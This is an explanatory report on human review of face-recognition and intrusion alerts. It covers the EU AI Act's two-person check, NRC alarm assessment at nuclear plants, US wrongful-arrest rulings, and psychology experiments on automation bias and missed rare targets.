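The two-person check therefore doesn't apply to software that identifies nobody, even if its alert leads to an armed response. The drone that tracks stolen nuclear material is an example. But if the drone also photographed a van's driver and searched a watchlist for the face, acting on that identification could require two reviewers.

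### What nuclear sites have to assess

At American nuclear plants, the company that holds the operating licence (the licensee) must assess alarms. The NRC's 2020 account of this duty allows the licensee to use closed-circuit cameras, guards in towers, or officers who go to the place where the alarm sounded. The licensee can also add equipment that immediately replays the video from the moment of the alarm.

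The NRC expects this assessment to identify real intrusions correctly even when intruders move quickly, use camouflage or trigger many alarms at once. It must also work under normal conditions that affect visibility, such as weather and poor light. The NRC is demanding a result, whereas Article 14(5) demands a procedure. A plant would fail the NRC's test if two reviewers both missed a camouflaged intruder, but it could pass with one reviewer who recognised every intruder in time.

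The NRC's account applies to alarms from intrusion sensors and doesn't set a separate standard for AI. If software analyses the video and classifies an alarm as harmless, the licensee still has a duty to know whether the classification is correct.

The IAEA issues guidance that national authorities can build into their own rules. The guidance makes assessment part of detection and advises calling in specialists when officers can't resolve a radiation alarm. Specialists can then review difficult alarms without having to check every hospital patient who sets off a detector, but this depends on the first officer recognising when an alarm is difficult.

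A European nuclear plant might have to meet both its alarm-assessment duties and Article 14(5). Suppose guards must leave within a minute to stop an intruder, and each of two reviewers needs 40 seconds to compare a face with a watchlist picture. The guards will leave too late if the reviewers work one after the other, which takes 80 seconds, but will have 20 seconds to spare if they work at the same time.

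The plant can avoid most of this conflict by handling an intrusion separately from the question of who the intruder is. When a fence sensor and ordinary video show that someone has climbed into a prohibited area, guards can respond without relying on face recognition. They need two people to confirm the identification only if they want to act on it, for example by treating the intruder as a known armed adversary. The difficult case is a person who looks like any other visitor and raises concern only because their name is on a watchlist.

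Intrusion-detection software that doesn't identify individuals might still be high-risk under the AI Act, because the list of high-risk uses covers some safety components in electricity supply. Orrick explains that the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" to focus on systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, while keeping systems whose failure would endanger people. Sabotage at a reactor could endanger people, but it is less certain that software monitoring the fence counts as a component of electricity supply. If it did, the general oversight rules would apply, but not the two-person check.

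### Why police treat a match as a lead

Many police policies treat a face match as an investigative lead, so detectives may use it to decide whom to investigate but need further evidence before making an arrest. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed a crime.

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, applied this requirement to a face match in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective, Ryan Kilmer, over a wrongful arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

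*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, explains the reasoning in detail. Kilmer had an arrest warrant, and a warrant that appears valid usually defeats a claim of false arrest. But it doesn't protect an officer who obtained it by deliberately or recklessly misleading the court about something essential. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer said that Osorio's photograph had been found with "investigative tools" and that it matched the bank's video. He didn't disclose that the tool was face recognition. Nothing else in the complaint connected Osorio with the crime.

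Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had prohibited officers from relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that earlier cases had prohibited arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the violation was obvious even without those cases. He compared unquestioning trust in the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether a passer-by had robbed a bank.

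An earlier ruling had protected an officer who failed to check information in an FBI file. Meredith distinguished that case because nobody had accused the officer of misleading the court. He also considered failing to check the FBI's work different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

The ruling is preliminary. At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still obtain immunity once both sides have produced evidence. The ruling also doesn't settle how much checking would be enough. Kilmer had sworn that he compared the photograph with the video, but the lawsuit alleges that he exercised no independent judgement and that the two men looked different. Meredith therefore didn't have to decide whether a careful comparison of the same two images could count as corroboration.

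Another federal case shows why corroboration needs to be independent. Detroit police used face recognition to find a suspect, Porcha Woodruff, and placed her photograph in a line-up. The carjacking victim picked Woodruff, who was innocent. Woodruff sued the detective, but Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). White reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Levy found the arrest troubling but concluded that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause.

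The victim's choice from the line-up gave the detective a second piece of evidence, which Kilmer allegedly lacked. But face recognition selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may make the same mistake as the software. Detroit police now refuse to make arrests based on a face match alone or on such a line-up. Their policy is stricter than the result in Woodruff's case, which concerned one detective's personal liability. The city had left the lawsuit by agreement in November 2024.

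The same distinction matters when police apply for a warrant to search a home. In January 2025, an Ohio judge, Richard McMonagle, compared a face match to an anonymous tip, which can't establish probable cause by itself. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, the detectives' warrant application didn't disclose that they had used face recognition, or that the software had returned eight photographs, only two of which showed their suspect. McMonagle excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

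Local rules vary. The police in Florence, Kentucky, where Kilmer works, already had a policy that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith treated this policy as a warning to Kilmer. The police in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

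Britain's railway police also require more than an alert before an arrest or search. An operator reviews the match, and then an officer does. This resembles the EU's two-person check, but the officer learns of the match after the operator has accepted it, so the two judgements are not fully independent.

### When the machine may act alone

Under the AI Act's exclusion for identity checks, an access gate can admit people without a human reviewer. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a "smart corridor", which photographs people from several angles as they walk through and compares them with a database of registered visitors. Registered people can pass without stopping, and automatic doors or security staff can turn back everyone else.

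This makes sense if the main concern is the rights of the person at the door. Someone wrongly rejected can usually call a guard and show another document. At a nuclear plant, admitting an impostor is the more dangerous mistake, and nobody reviews it if the door opens automatically. Its operator might therefore want a guard to look at each person entering the most sensitive areas, even though Article 14(5) doesn't require it.

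Automatic clearance of airport baggage creates a similar difficulty. The draft guidelines treat software that detects suspicious objects at an airport as object recognition without biometric data, so the two-person check doesn't apply. If such software cleared every bag in which it found nothing suspicious and sent only the others to a screener, no screener would see a weapon that the software missed. Reviewing the alerts more carefully would not help, but screeners could inspect a random sample of cleared bags to estimate how often the software misses something.

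### What the rules leave open

Article 14(5) requires two checks by competent and trained reviewers but sets no maximum error rate. Two people who each independently accept 5% of false alerts will make far fewer wrong confirmations together than two who each accept 30%, but both pairs could meet the requirement for two checks. Competence could mean passing a test on realistic alerts or just attending a course. The deployer would learn much more from a test, especially one that included the kind of lookalikes the software tends to select.

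The time available also depends on the site. The AI Act's preamble discourages unnecessary delay but gives no specific time limit, and a limit that suited a railway station might be too long for a reactor. A site can set its own deadline based on the time its guards need. It must then decide what happens if only one reviewer has answered by the deadline. Under Article 14(5), the deployer can't treat the missing answer as approval.

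Under Article 14, reviewers should have the means to interpret the system's output, but the article doesn't specify whether they should see the similarity score, the other possible matches or a colleague's answer. The American cases show that a judge who is told only that "investigative tools" identified a suspect can't ask how reliable those tools are, and may not realise, if shown a single match, that the software also suggested other people.

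Fewer safeguards apply when an operator dismisses an alert than when they confirm one. The NRC's standard does cover wrong dismissals, because a licensee that dismisses a real intrusion has failed to identify it. Article 14(5) requires a second person only when the deployer wants to act on an alert, so one operator could dismiss a true alert without anyone else having to review it. Keeping the images from dismissed alerts would let a supervisor check a sample later, though privacy rules may limit how long a site can store them.

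## Experiments on accepting a false alert

A reviewer who accepts a false watchlist alert is judging that photographs of two different people show the same person. The reviewer in the camera example does this for 5% of false alerts, but people in face-matching experiments usually make this error much more often.

Matching photographs is easy for someone who knows the person in them, but guards rarely know the people on a watchlist. Average accuracy with unfamiliar faces is often only 70% to 80%, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Guessing would give 50% when half the pairs match.

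### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task that Australian passport officers do every day. Software compares an applicant's photograph with a database of more than a million passport photographs and displays a list of the eight most similar. The officer has to decide whether any of the eight shows the applicant, which would suggest that the applicant already has a passport under another name. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant in half of the lists and gave people up to 18 seconds for each list.

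The 48 untrained participants were right on 47.6% of lists. The 24 passport officers, whose job included such checks, were right on 48.1%. Officers with more years of service did no better. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right on 69.1%.

When the list contained no match, the officers and untrained participants wrongly confirmed a stranger as the match roughly half the time. They made about as many errors on lists that did contain a match.

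White and colleagues compare their results with a 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, in which people made errors on only 30% of ten-face lists. The photographs in that experiment were taken minutes apart, whereas the adult passport photographs were almost ten years apart on average. Ageing makes a true match harder to see, but it can't explain the errors on lists that contained no match. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which could search a million faces for the closest lookalikes. Earlier experimenters had picked similar faces by hand from small collections.

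A watchlist camera selects its false alerts in the same way, so the reviewer sees only the strangers who are hardest to reject.

This may also explain an unexpected result in the passport experiment. Participants did slightly worse with Caucasian applicants (48% correct) than with others (52%), although people usually find faces of their own ethnicity easier to match. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more faces to search for a Caucasian lookalike. The researchers hadn't planned to compare ethnic groups and offer this only as a possible explanation.

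The length of the list also affects how often reviewers accept a stranger. A reviewer with an independent 8% chance of accepting each of eight strangers would accept at least one on about half of the lists. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) cites a study in which novices and professional reviewers both made more errors as the list grew. A camera that displays only the best match should therefore cause fewer wrong confirmations per alert, but the reviewer would never see a true match that the software ranked second.

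People also make face-matching errors when they see the person directly. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared identity photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. A police officer who compares a passenger in a station with a watchlist picture has a similar task.

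### How the machine's answer changes the reviewer's

A watchlist reviewer also knows what the software has concluded before looking at the faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested how this knowledge affects people's judgments. They showed students 210 pairs of faces, 15 of which were pairs of different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%. They told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels and another 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

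Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran a larger experiment with fewer faces. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers in Maryland to 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them matches. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on every pair, and for each pair, half of them saw the wrong label.

The table gives the share of pairs of strangers that people accepted as the same person.

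| Experiment | No answer from the machine | Machine's answer: "different" | Machine's answer: "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, instruction to ignore labels | 37% | 31% | 39% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, instruction to check labels | 31% | 30% | 52% |
| Howard and colleagues | 19% | 17% | 25% |

In the middle row, students were barely more accurate with a correct label than with none, but a wrong label raised their error rate from 31% to 52%. Telling students to ignore the labels seems to have helped, but those students were still more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones.

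To study people who have learned to trust the machine, Fysh and Bindemann also gave a third group of 30 students two blocks of 70 pairs with no wrong labels, and told them after each answer in the first block whether they were right. In the last block, which included some wrong labels, accuracy on pairs of strangers was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of strangers in that block, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students' situation was closer to that of a guard at a badge gate whose software is nearly always right than to that of a guard at a watchlist camera with ten false alerts a day.

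### Less able, or more willing?

The labels could have had this effect by distracting people from the faces, which would have made them worse at telling strangers apart. Or people might have seen the faces just as well but needed less resemblance before they said "same". According to Howard and colleagues, Fysh and Bindemann's results had suggested distraction, and they used signal detection theory to test that explanation.

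People's ability to tell faces apart (sensitivity, or d′) was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 when the label was "different" and 1.24 when it was "same". The margins of error overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that labels reduced sensitivity, though a small loss is possible. Labels did change response bias. When the label was "same", people accepted 72% of true matches instead of 66%, and 25% of pairs showing different people instead of 17%. Near the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the shift was large enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

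A reviewer of watchlist alerts is always in the "same" column of the table, because the software shows them only faces it has matched. Volunteers who saw the label "same" were only about three times as likely to accept a true match as a stranger (72% against 25%), so a confirmation from such a reviewer adds little evidence. The reviewer in the camera example is 18 times as likely to accept a true alert as a false one. If that reviewer performed like Howard's volunteers, about one in 1,400 confirmed alerts would be real, compared with one in 4,000 alerts before review. The volunteers were untrained and the pairs were deliberately difficult, but false alerts also involve faces that are difficult to tell apart.

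The experiment also bears on the two-person check in the EU's AI Act. Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted identifications made by people (18%) than by a computer (8%), yet both kinds of label had nearly the same effect. Volunteers accepted strangers labelled "same" more often than strangers labelled "different", by 8.7 percentage points when the source was a computer and 8.3 points when it was a person. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's answer is therefore likely to lean towards it, even if they distrust the colleague's judgement.

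Working together openly also has benefits. Howard and colleagues cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton (2015) in which pairs matched faces better than individuals did. But the pairs did no better than their stronger member, or did worse than two people with independent errors should.

### When following the machine helps

The machine's answers look harmful so far, partly because many of them were made wrong on purpose in the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann and by Howard and colleagues. Carragher and Hancock used a much more accurate machine. In each of their five experiments, adults recruited online in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then 84 more with the machine's answer on the screen. Half of the pairs were matches.

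In the first experiment, the machine was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. Average accuracy rose from 75% to 83% with the machine's answers, while a control group that received no answers stayed at 75%. Participants would have scored 97.6% if they had copied every answer, but they overruled the machine on many pairs where it was right and often accepted its answer on the few where it was wrong.

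However, people seem to notice when a machine's answers are poor and give them little weight. When Carragher and Hancock used a machine that was right on only 55% of pairs, participants' accuracy was 74%, about the same as without it. The result was similar when they told participants only that the machine would be right on "most" pairs.

The last of the five experiments tested whether people catch a machine's obvious mistakes, which is the usual reason for keeping a person in the loop. One version of the machine made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Participants still became less accurate on those pairs when they saw the machine's wrong answer. Their overall accuracy with this machine was 83%, lower than the 90.5% the machine scored alone.

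Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared these results with statistical models of how two decision-makers can combine their judgements, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. According to a summary by Mueller and colleagues, people used the machine about as well as some of the least efficient models predict.

The same shortfall appears in tasks other than face matching. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments with over 300 measured effects. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The AI was often the better of the two, so this result doesn't mean that people did worse with AI than without it. The combination did better than either alone when people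 outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A reviewer is therefore more likely to improve the decision if they have evidence that the software lacks, such as a badge record or a view of what the person is doing, than if they only look at the same two photographs.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults 78 difficult pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered, saw the answer from a machine that was right on 92.3% of pairs, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%.

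Across all participants, the machine's advice turned 1,513 wrong answers into right ones and 138 right answers into wrong ones. People switched to the machine's answer about as often when it was right (16% of cases) as when it was wrong (18%). They gained from the advice because the machine was right 12 times as often as it was wrong.

If they had switched at those rates regardless of the machine's accuracy, its advice would have stopped helping once it was right on fewer than about 52% of pairs. This is consistent with Carragher and Hancock's finding that a machine with 55% accuracy neither helped nor harmed people's performance.

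A watchlist camera is far below that point, since only about one alert in 4,000 in the camera example is real. If the reviewer leans towards the software's answer on these alerts, nearly every change of mind will be a mistake. A reviewer would probably learn to distrust such a camera, and could then make the opposite mistake of dismissing a true alert.

### Showing the similarity score

Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify whether a reviewer should see the software's similarity score. The score is the simplest explanation a system can give for an alert. In principle, it lets a reviewer rely on the software when the score is far above the threshold and check more carefully when the score is close to it.

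Carragher and Hancock tested this by adding a score to the answer "same" or "different". Accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with scores and from 75% to 83% without them, but the difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant.

Mueller and colleagues tested scores under more realistic conditions. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people, first alone and then with help from a real face-recognition system. Fifty-four participants saw the system's scores and 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those without scores became more inclined to say "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The system was right on every pair and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate, yet no participant got every pair right.

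A confidence score can also mislead people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a criminal's photograph with three candidates supposedly returned by a face-recognition search. The researchers gave each candidate a random confidence score, but people rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the criminal. In another version of the task, the researchers attached random biographical details instead, and people most often misidentified the candidate whose details suggested guilt.

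Scores did not make people reliably more accurate in any of these experiments. They changed how confident people were or which face seemed most similar. When the reviewer is comparing a single pair, a low score can be a useful reason to be careful. With a list of faces, scores can lead the reviewer to decide before comparing them, so it would be sensible to hide the scores, and any criminal record, until the reviewer has looked at every face.

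A reviewer is likely to rely on the software most when the picture is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's answer affected people more when the faces were masked. An intruder who covers part of their face would create the same condition.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

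Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's did not protect participants in Hua and colleagues' study from its errors. They did this for every pair, but on the six pairs where the machine was wrong, they were less accurate after seeing its answer than before.

No participant saw the machine's answer straight away, so the experiment can't show whether answering first is better. It may also have underestimated the benefit of answering first, since participants couldn't look at the faces again before giving their final answer. A real reviewer who disagreed with the software could go back and check.

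People whose first answer was a guess switched to the machine's wrong answer in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for people who had been definite. A site that records the reviewer's first answer and confidence could send the guesses to a second person instead of relying on the software's answer.

People became more confident after seeing the machine's answer. They called 34% of their first answers definite and 44% of their final ones. The extra confidence was justified in this experiment, because the accuracy of definite answers also rose, from 74% to 87%. With a less accurate machine, people could gain the same confidence while giving worse answers.

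In a stricter form of independence, the reviewer never sees the machine's answer, and a formula combines the two judgements. Carragher and Hancock report that Phillips and colleagues (2018) combined people's and algorithms' answers in this way and achieved higher accuracy than either people or algorithms alone. The formula can give more weight to whichever has the better record, which people find difficult to do themselves. Of the remedies tested here, this one has the best evidence of making the reviewer and machine together more accurate than the better of the two alone.

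Hiding the software's result from the reviewer is difficult with watchlist alerts, because a reviewer who receives only alerts knows that the software has found a match. A site would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected, and the reviewer would spend time checking those too. That may be practical for investigators searching an archive, but less so for a guard with one minute to answer.

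### Better reviewers

The largest differences in these experiments are between people. White and colleagues tested passport staff in 2015, and individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% on the same task with the same software.

The examiners were better at rejecting wrong faces, which is the skill needed against false alerts. They chose a wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than the other groups when the list contained a match, and made about 25 points fewer errors when it didn't. They were just as likely as the other groups to say that no match was present when there was one. The researchers found no difference in response bias between the groups, so the examiners weren't just more reluctant to choose.

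People with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces can do equally well. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a test of seven such "super-recognizers" on the same kind of candidate list. They were right on 76% of lists, and students on 46%. On a difficult test with single pairs of faces, super-recognizers scored 97%, forensic examiners 90% and students 82%. The differences between super-recognizers and examiners weren't statistically significant, and the groups were small.

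It is much less clear that training produces such people. The Australian examiners had more training than their colleagues, but they had also stayed in a job that suited people who were good at it. White and colleagues point out that nobody had validated the official training guidelines experimentally and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy. They cite better evidence that telling people after each decision whether they were right improves accuracy. Guards rarely get such feedback, because nobody establishes the true identity of most people who pass a camera.

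Selection is therefore the safer choice. A site can choose the candidates who do best on a test made from its own software's lookalikes. Good face matchers tend to remain better when they have help. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that participants who were highly accurate with a machine's help tended to be accurate without it. But Carragher and Hancock found that a person's initial ability didn't predict how much the machine would improve it. Choosing skilled reviewers raises initial accuracy, but they may still not know when to overrule the software.

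### How far the results carry over

Real matches were far more common in these experiments than they are among alerts. Most of the experiments used real matches in half of the cases, and those by Mueller and colleagues and by Fysh and Bindemann used them in about 90%. A reviewer who knows that almost every alert is false will probably be less likely to say "match". Guards may therefore confirm false alerts less often, and dismiss true ones more often, than the laboratory error rates suggest.

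Most participants were students or paid volunteers with no training and nothing at stake. White and colleagues tested passport officers and found that doing the job every day doesn't by itself make people more accurate. Real consequences could still make a reviewer more or less willing to confirm an alert. A guard may accept weaker evidence than a volunteer would for fear of missing a saboteur, or demand stronger evidence for fear of sending armed officers after an innocent visitor.

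Researchers have begun to study people and decisions closer to security work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined automation bias in national security decisions with participants in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

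The machine errors in the face-matching experiments were mostly artificial. Carragher and Hancock, and Hua and colleagues, used face-recognition networks that judged every test pair correctly, so the researchers reversed the networks' answers on a few pairs, usually those closest to the threshold. Real errors on poor camera images may be harder to spot. Carragher and Hancock found that pairs of strangers the network rated as more similar were also somewhat harder for people, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). People and software therefore don't always confuse the same strangers, so reviewers may catch some false alerts.

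White and colleagues suggest that organisations measure their own reviewers' performance by adding known matches to routine work. To test how reviewers handle false alerts, a site would need to add pairs that its software scored above the threshold but that are known to show different people, and count how many its reviewers accept.

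## Experiments on dismissing a true alert

A reviewer who sees ten false alerts a day and one real intruder a year may come to dismiss almost everything, including the intruder. Psychologists have studied three possible causes: real threats are rare, earlier alarms were false, and attention fades during a long watch. All three apply to the guard in the camera example, who might therefore dismiss far more than the 10% of true alerts used in the calculation.

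### Misses rise as threats become rare

Most research on rare threats uses visual search, in which people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They hardly ever reported a tool that wasn't there. Two years later, Wolfe's group found a similar increase in misses with realistic X-ray images of bags.

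In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer objects by analysing millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for prohibited items in X-rayed bags. The game had 78 prohibited items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of them appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these in only 27% of cases.

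| Task | How often the target appeared | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 50% | 7% |
| Tools among other objects | 1% | 30% |
| Weapons in X-rayed bags | 50% | 20% |
| Weapons in X-rayed bags | 2% | 46% |
| Smartphone game | More than 1% | 8% |
| Smartphone game | Less than 0.15% | 73% |

In the game, each tenfold fall in an item's frequency reduced detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The players were not professionals, and they had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. A guard may have the same problem with a kind of attack that has never happened at the site.

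Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave 125 new American screeners five sets of X-ray images. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they detected threats better in the fourth set and kept part of that improvement in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

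### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

When targets are rare, people seem to need stronger evidence before they say that one is present, and to stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looked at fewer objects in each picture and decided more quickly that nothing was there.

Haste alone doesn't explain the misses. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a 2010 study by Wolfe and Van Wert, who put a threat in 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search. People reported more threats that weren't there because their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed to answer "present", had fallen, but they didn't give that answer any faster.

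When targets are rare, people are right more often if they require stronger evidence before reporting one. But this can be the wrong adjustment at a nuclear plant, where missing an intruder does far more harm than checking a stranger a second time.

Feedback on whether their answers were right also affects how people judge rare targets. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 people to judge whether pictures of skin showed a cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, they missed more cancers when 20% of the pictures showed one than when 50% did. In other experiments, the effect disappeared without feedback, or people began to accept weaker examples as targets when targets became rare.

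Guards get uneven feedback on their decisions. If a guard sends a patrol to the fence and it finds a deer, the guard learns that the alert was false, but a guard who dismisses a true alert may never learn of the mistake. The feedback guards do get therefore tends to encourage more dismissals.

### When attention drifts

Psychologists call sustained watching for rare events vigilance, and the usual worry is that people detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in classic vigilance experiments the signal appears briefly and then disappears, whereas in image screening an X-ray stays on the screen until the screener moves on.

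A guard watching live video for an intruder has the first kind of task. A reviewer who receives an alert with a stored image has something closer to the second, because the alert calls their attention to the image and they can look at it again. Declining vigilance should therefore harm alert review less than unaided watching. It can still delay the reviewer's answer or make them careless.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue that inattention causes most of the rare-target effect. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

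People missed more targets when their minds were wandering. A statistical model that predicted misses from mind wandering alone did about as well as models that also used target frequency, while models without mind wandering did far worse. If this is right, a site might reduce wrong dismissals by making the work less monotonous, even if it can't make threats more common.

The evidence is fairly new and relies on people's reports of their own thoughts. People who noticed that they had answered carelessly might have been more willing to admit to daydreaming, although the researchers tried to limit this by giving no feedback. People whose minds wandered also took longer to decide that nothing was there, whereas people searching for rare targets usually decide faster. Inattention may therefore be one of several causes of missed targets.

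Research on moving scenes adds to the doubt about what causes misses. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving displays to activation thresholds rather than to stopping the search too soon. That is plausible for a guard watching live video, who has no single image to finish searching.

### What false alarms do to the response

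Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often the machine misses something. A guard who ignores a true alarm has complied too little, while one who never looks at the fence because its sensor is quiet may be relying on the sensor too much.

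Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested both tendencies with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm. Each of the other groups heard a spoken alert that either was always right, gave many false alarms, or missed most of these failures.

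In the group with many false alarms, 32 of the 72 alerts were false. These students still accepted 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% in the group whose alert was always right. Their speed changed more. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert instead of 0.41, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge first.

Despite checking, they accepted 35% of the false alerts and distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students who had no alarm (a d′ of 2.0 against 3.0). They also controlled the ball less well even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance.

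Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a clearer drop in compliance among student pilots, who performed a flying task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the flying task, perhaps because they gave the alerts less attention. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect.

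### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 alerts that warned working air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close together. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there didn't lose safe separation more often.

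Students and controllers faced about the same proportion of false alerts (44% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues), so that can't explain why the students did worse. A better explanation is that controllers already had the aircraft on their radar screens. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They had seen the problem for themselves, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the alert. The students had to switch tasks and interpret an awkward gauge.

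The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The students rarely ignored a true alert; they mainly lost time. Controllers who act before the alert avoid that delay. But the air traffic study compares facilities that may differ in traffic and staffing, so it can't rule out a small effect of false alerts.

Most security reviewers are more like the students than the controllers. A guard in an alarm station hasn't been following a face through the crowd before the camera flags it, or watching a stretch of fence before its sensor responds. A few seconds of replay helps, but the guard still has to build a picture of events that a controller would already have.

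False alerts are also far more common in the camera example than in either study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude warnings were a nuisance to controllers. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West Africa over 11 months to be false.

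Two true alerts in 11 months were too few to reliably measure whether controllers had begun to ignore them. Similarly, if a real intruder sets off an alert at a nuclear plant once a year or less, the plant's managers can't learn from ordinary records how often reviewers dismiss true alerts, so they have to run tests.

### Alerts that a machine has already selected

A person reviewing an alert doesn't have to search the bag, because the machine has already done so. The reviewer therefore can't miss a threat by stopping the search too soon. Threats are also less rare among the images the machine flags than among all images.

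Even so, only about one alert in 4,000 is real in the camera example, well below the frequency at which players of the smartphone game missed 73% of items. The game can't be used to estimate a miss rate for guards, but it suggests that real threats are still rare enough to be a concern after the machine has filtered what guards see. A police camera that searches for several hundred wanted people at a busy station could produce a much higher share of true alerts. If half of them were true, the reviewer would have little reason to expect the next one to be false.

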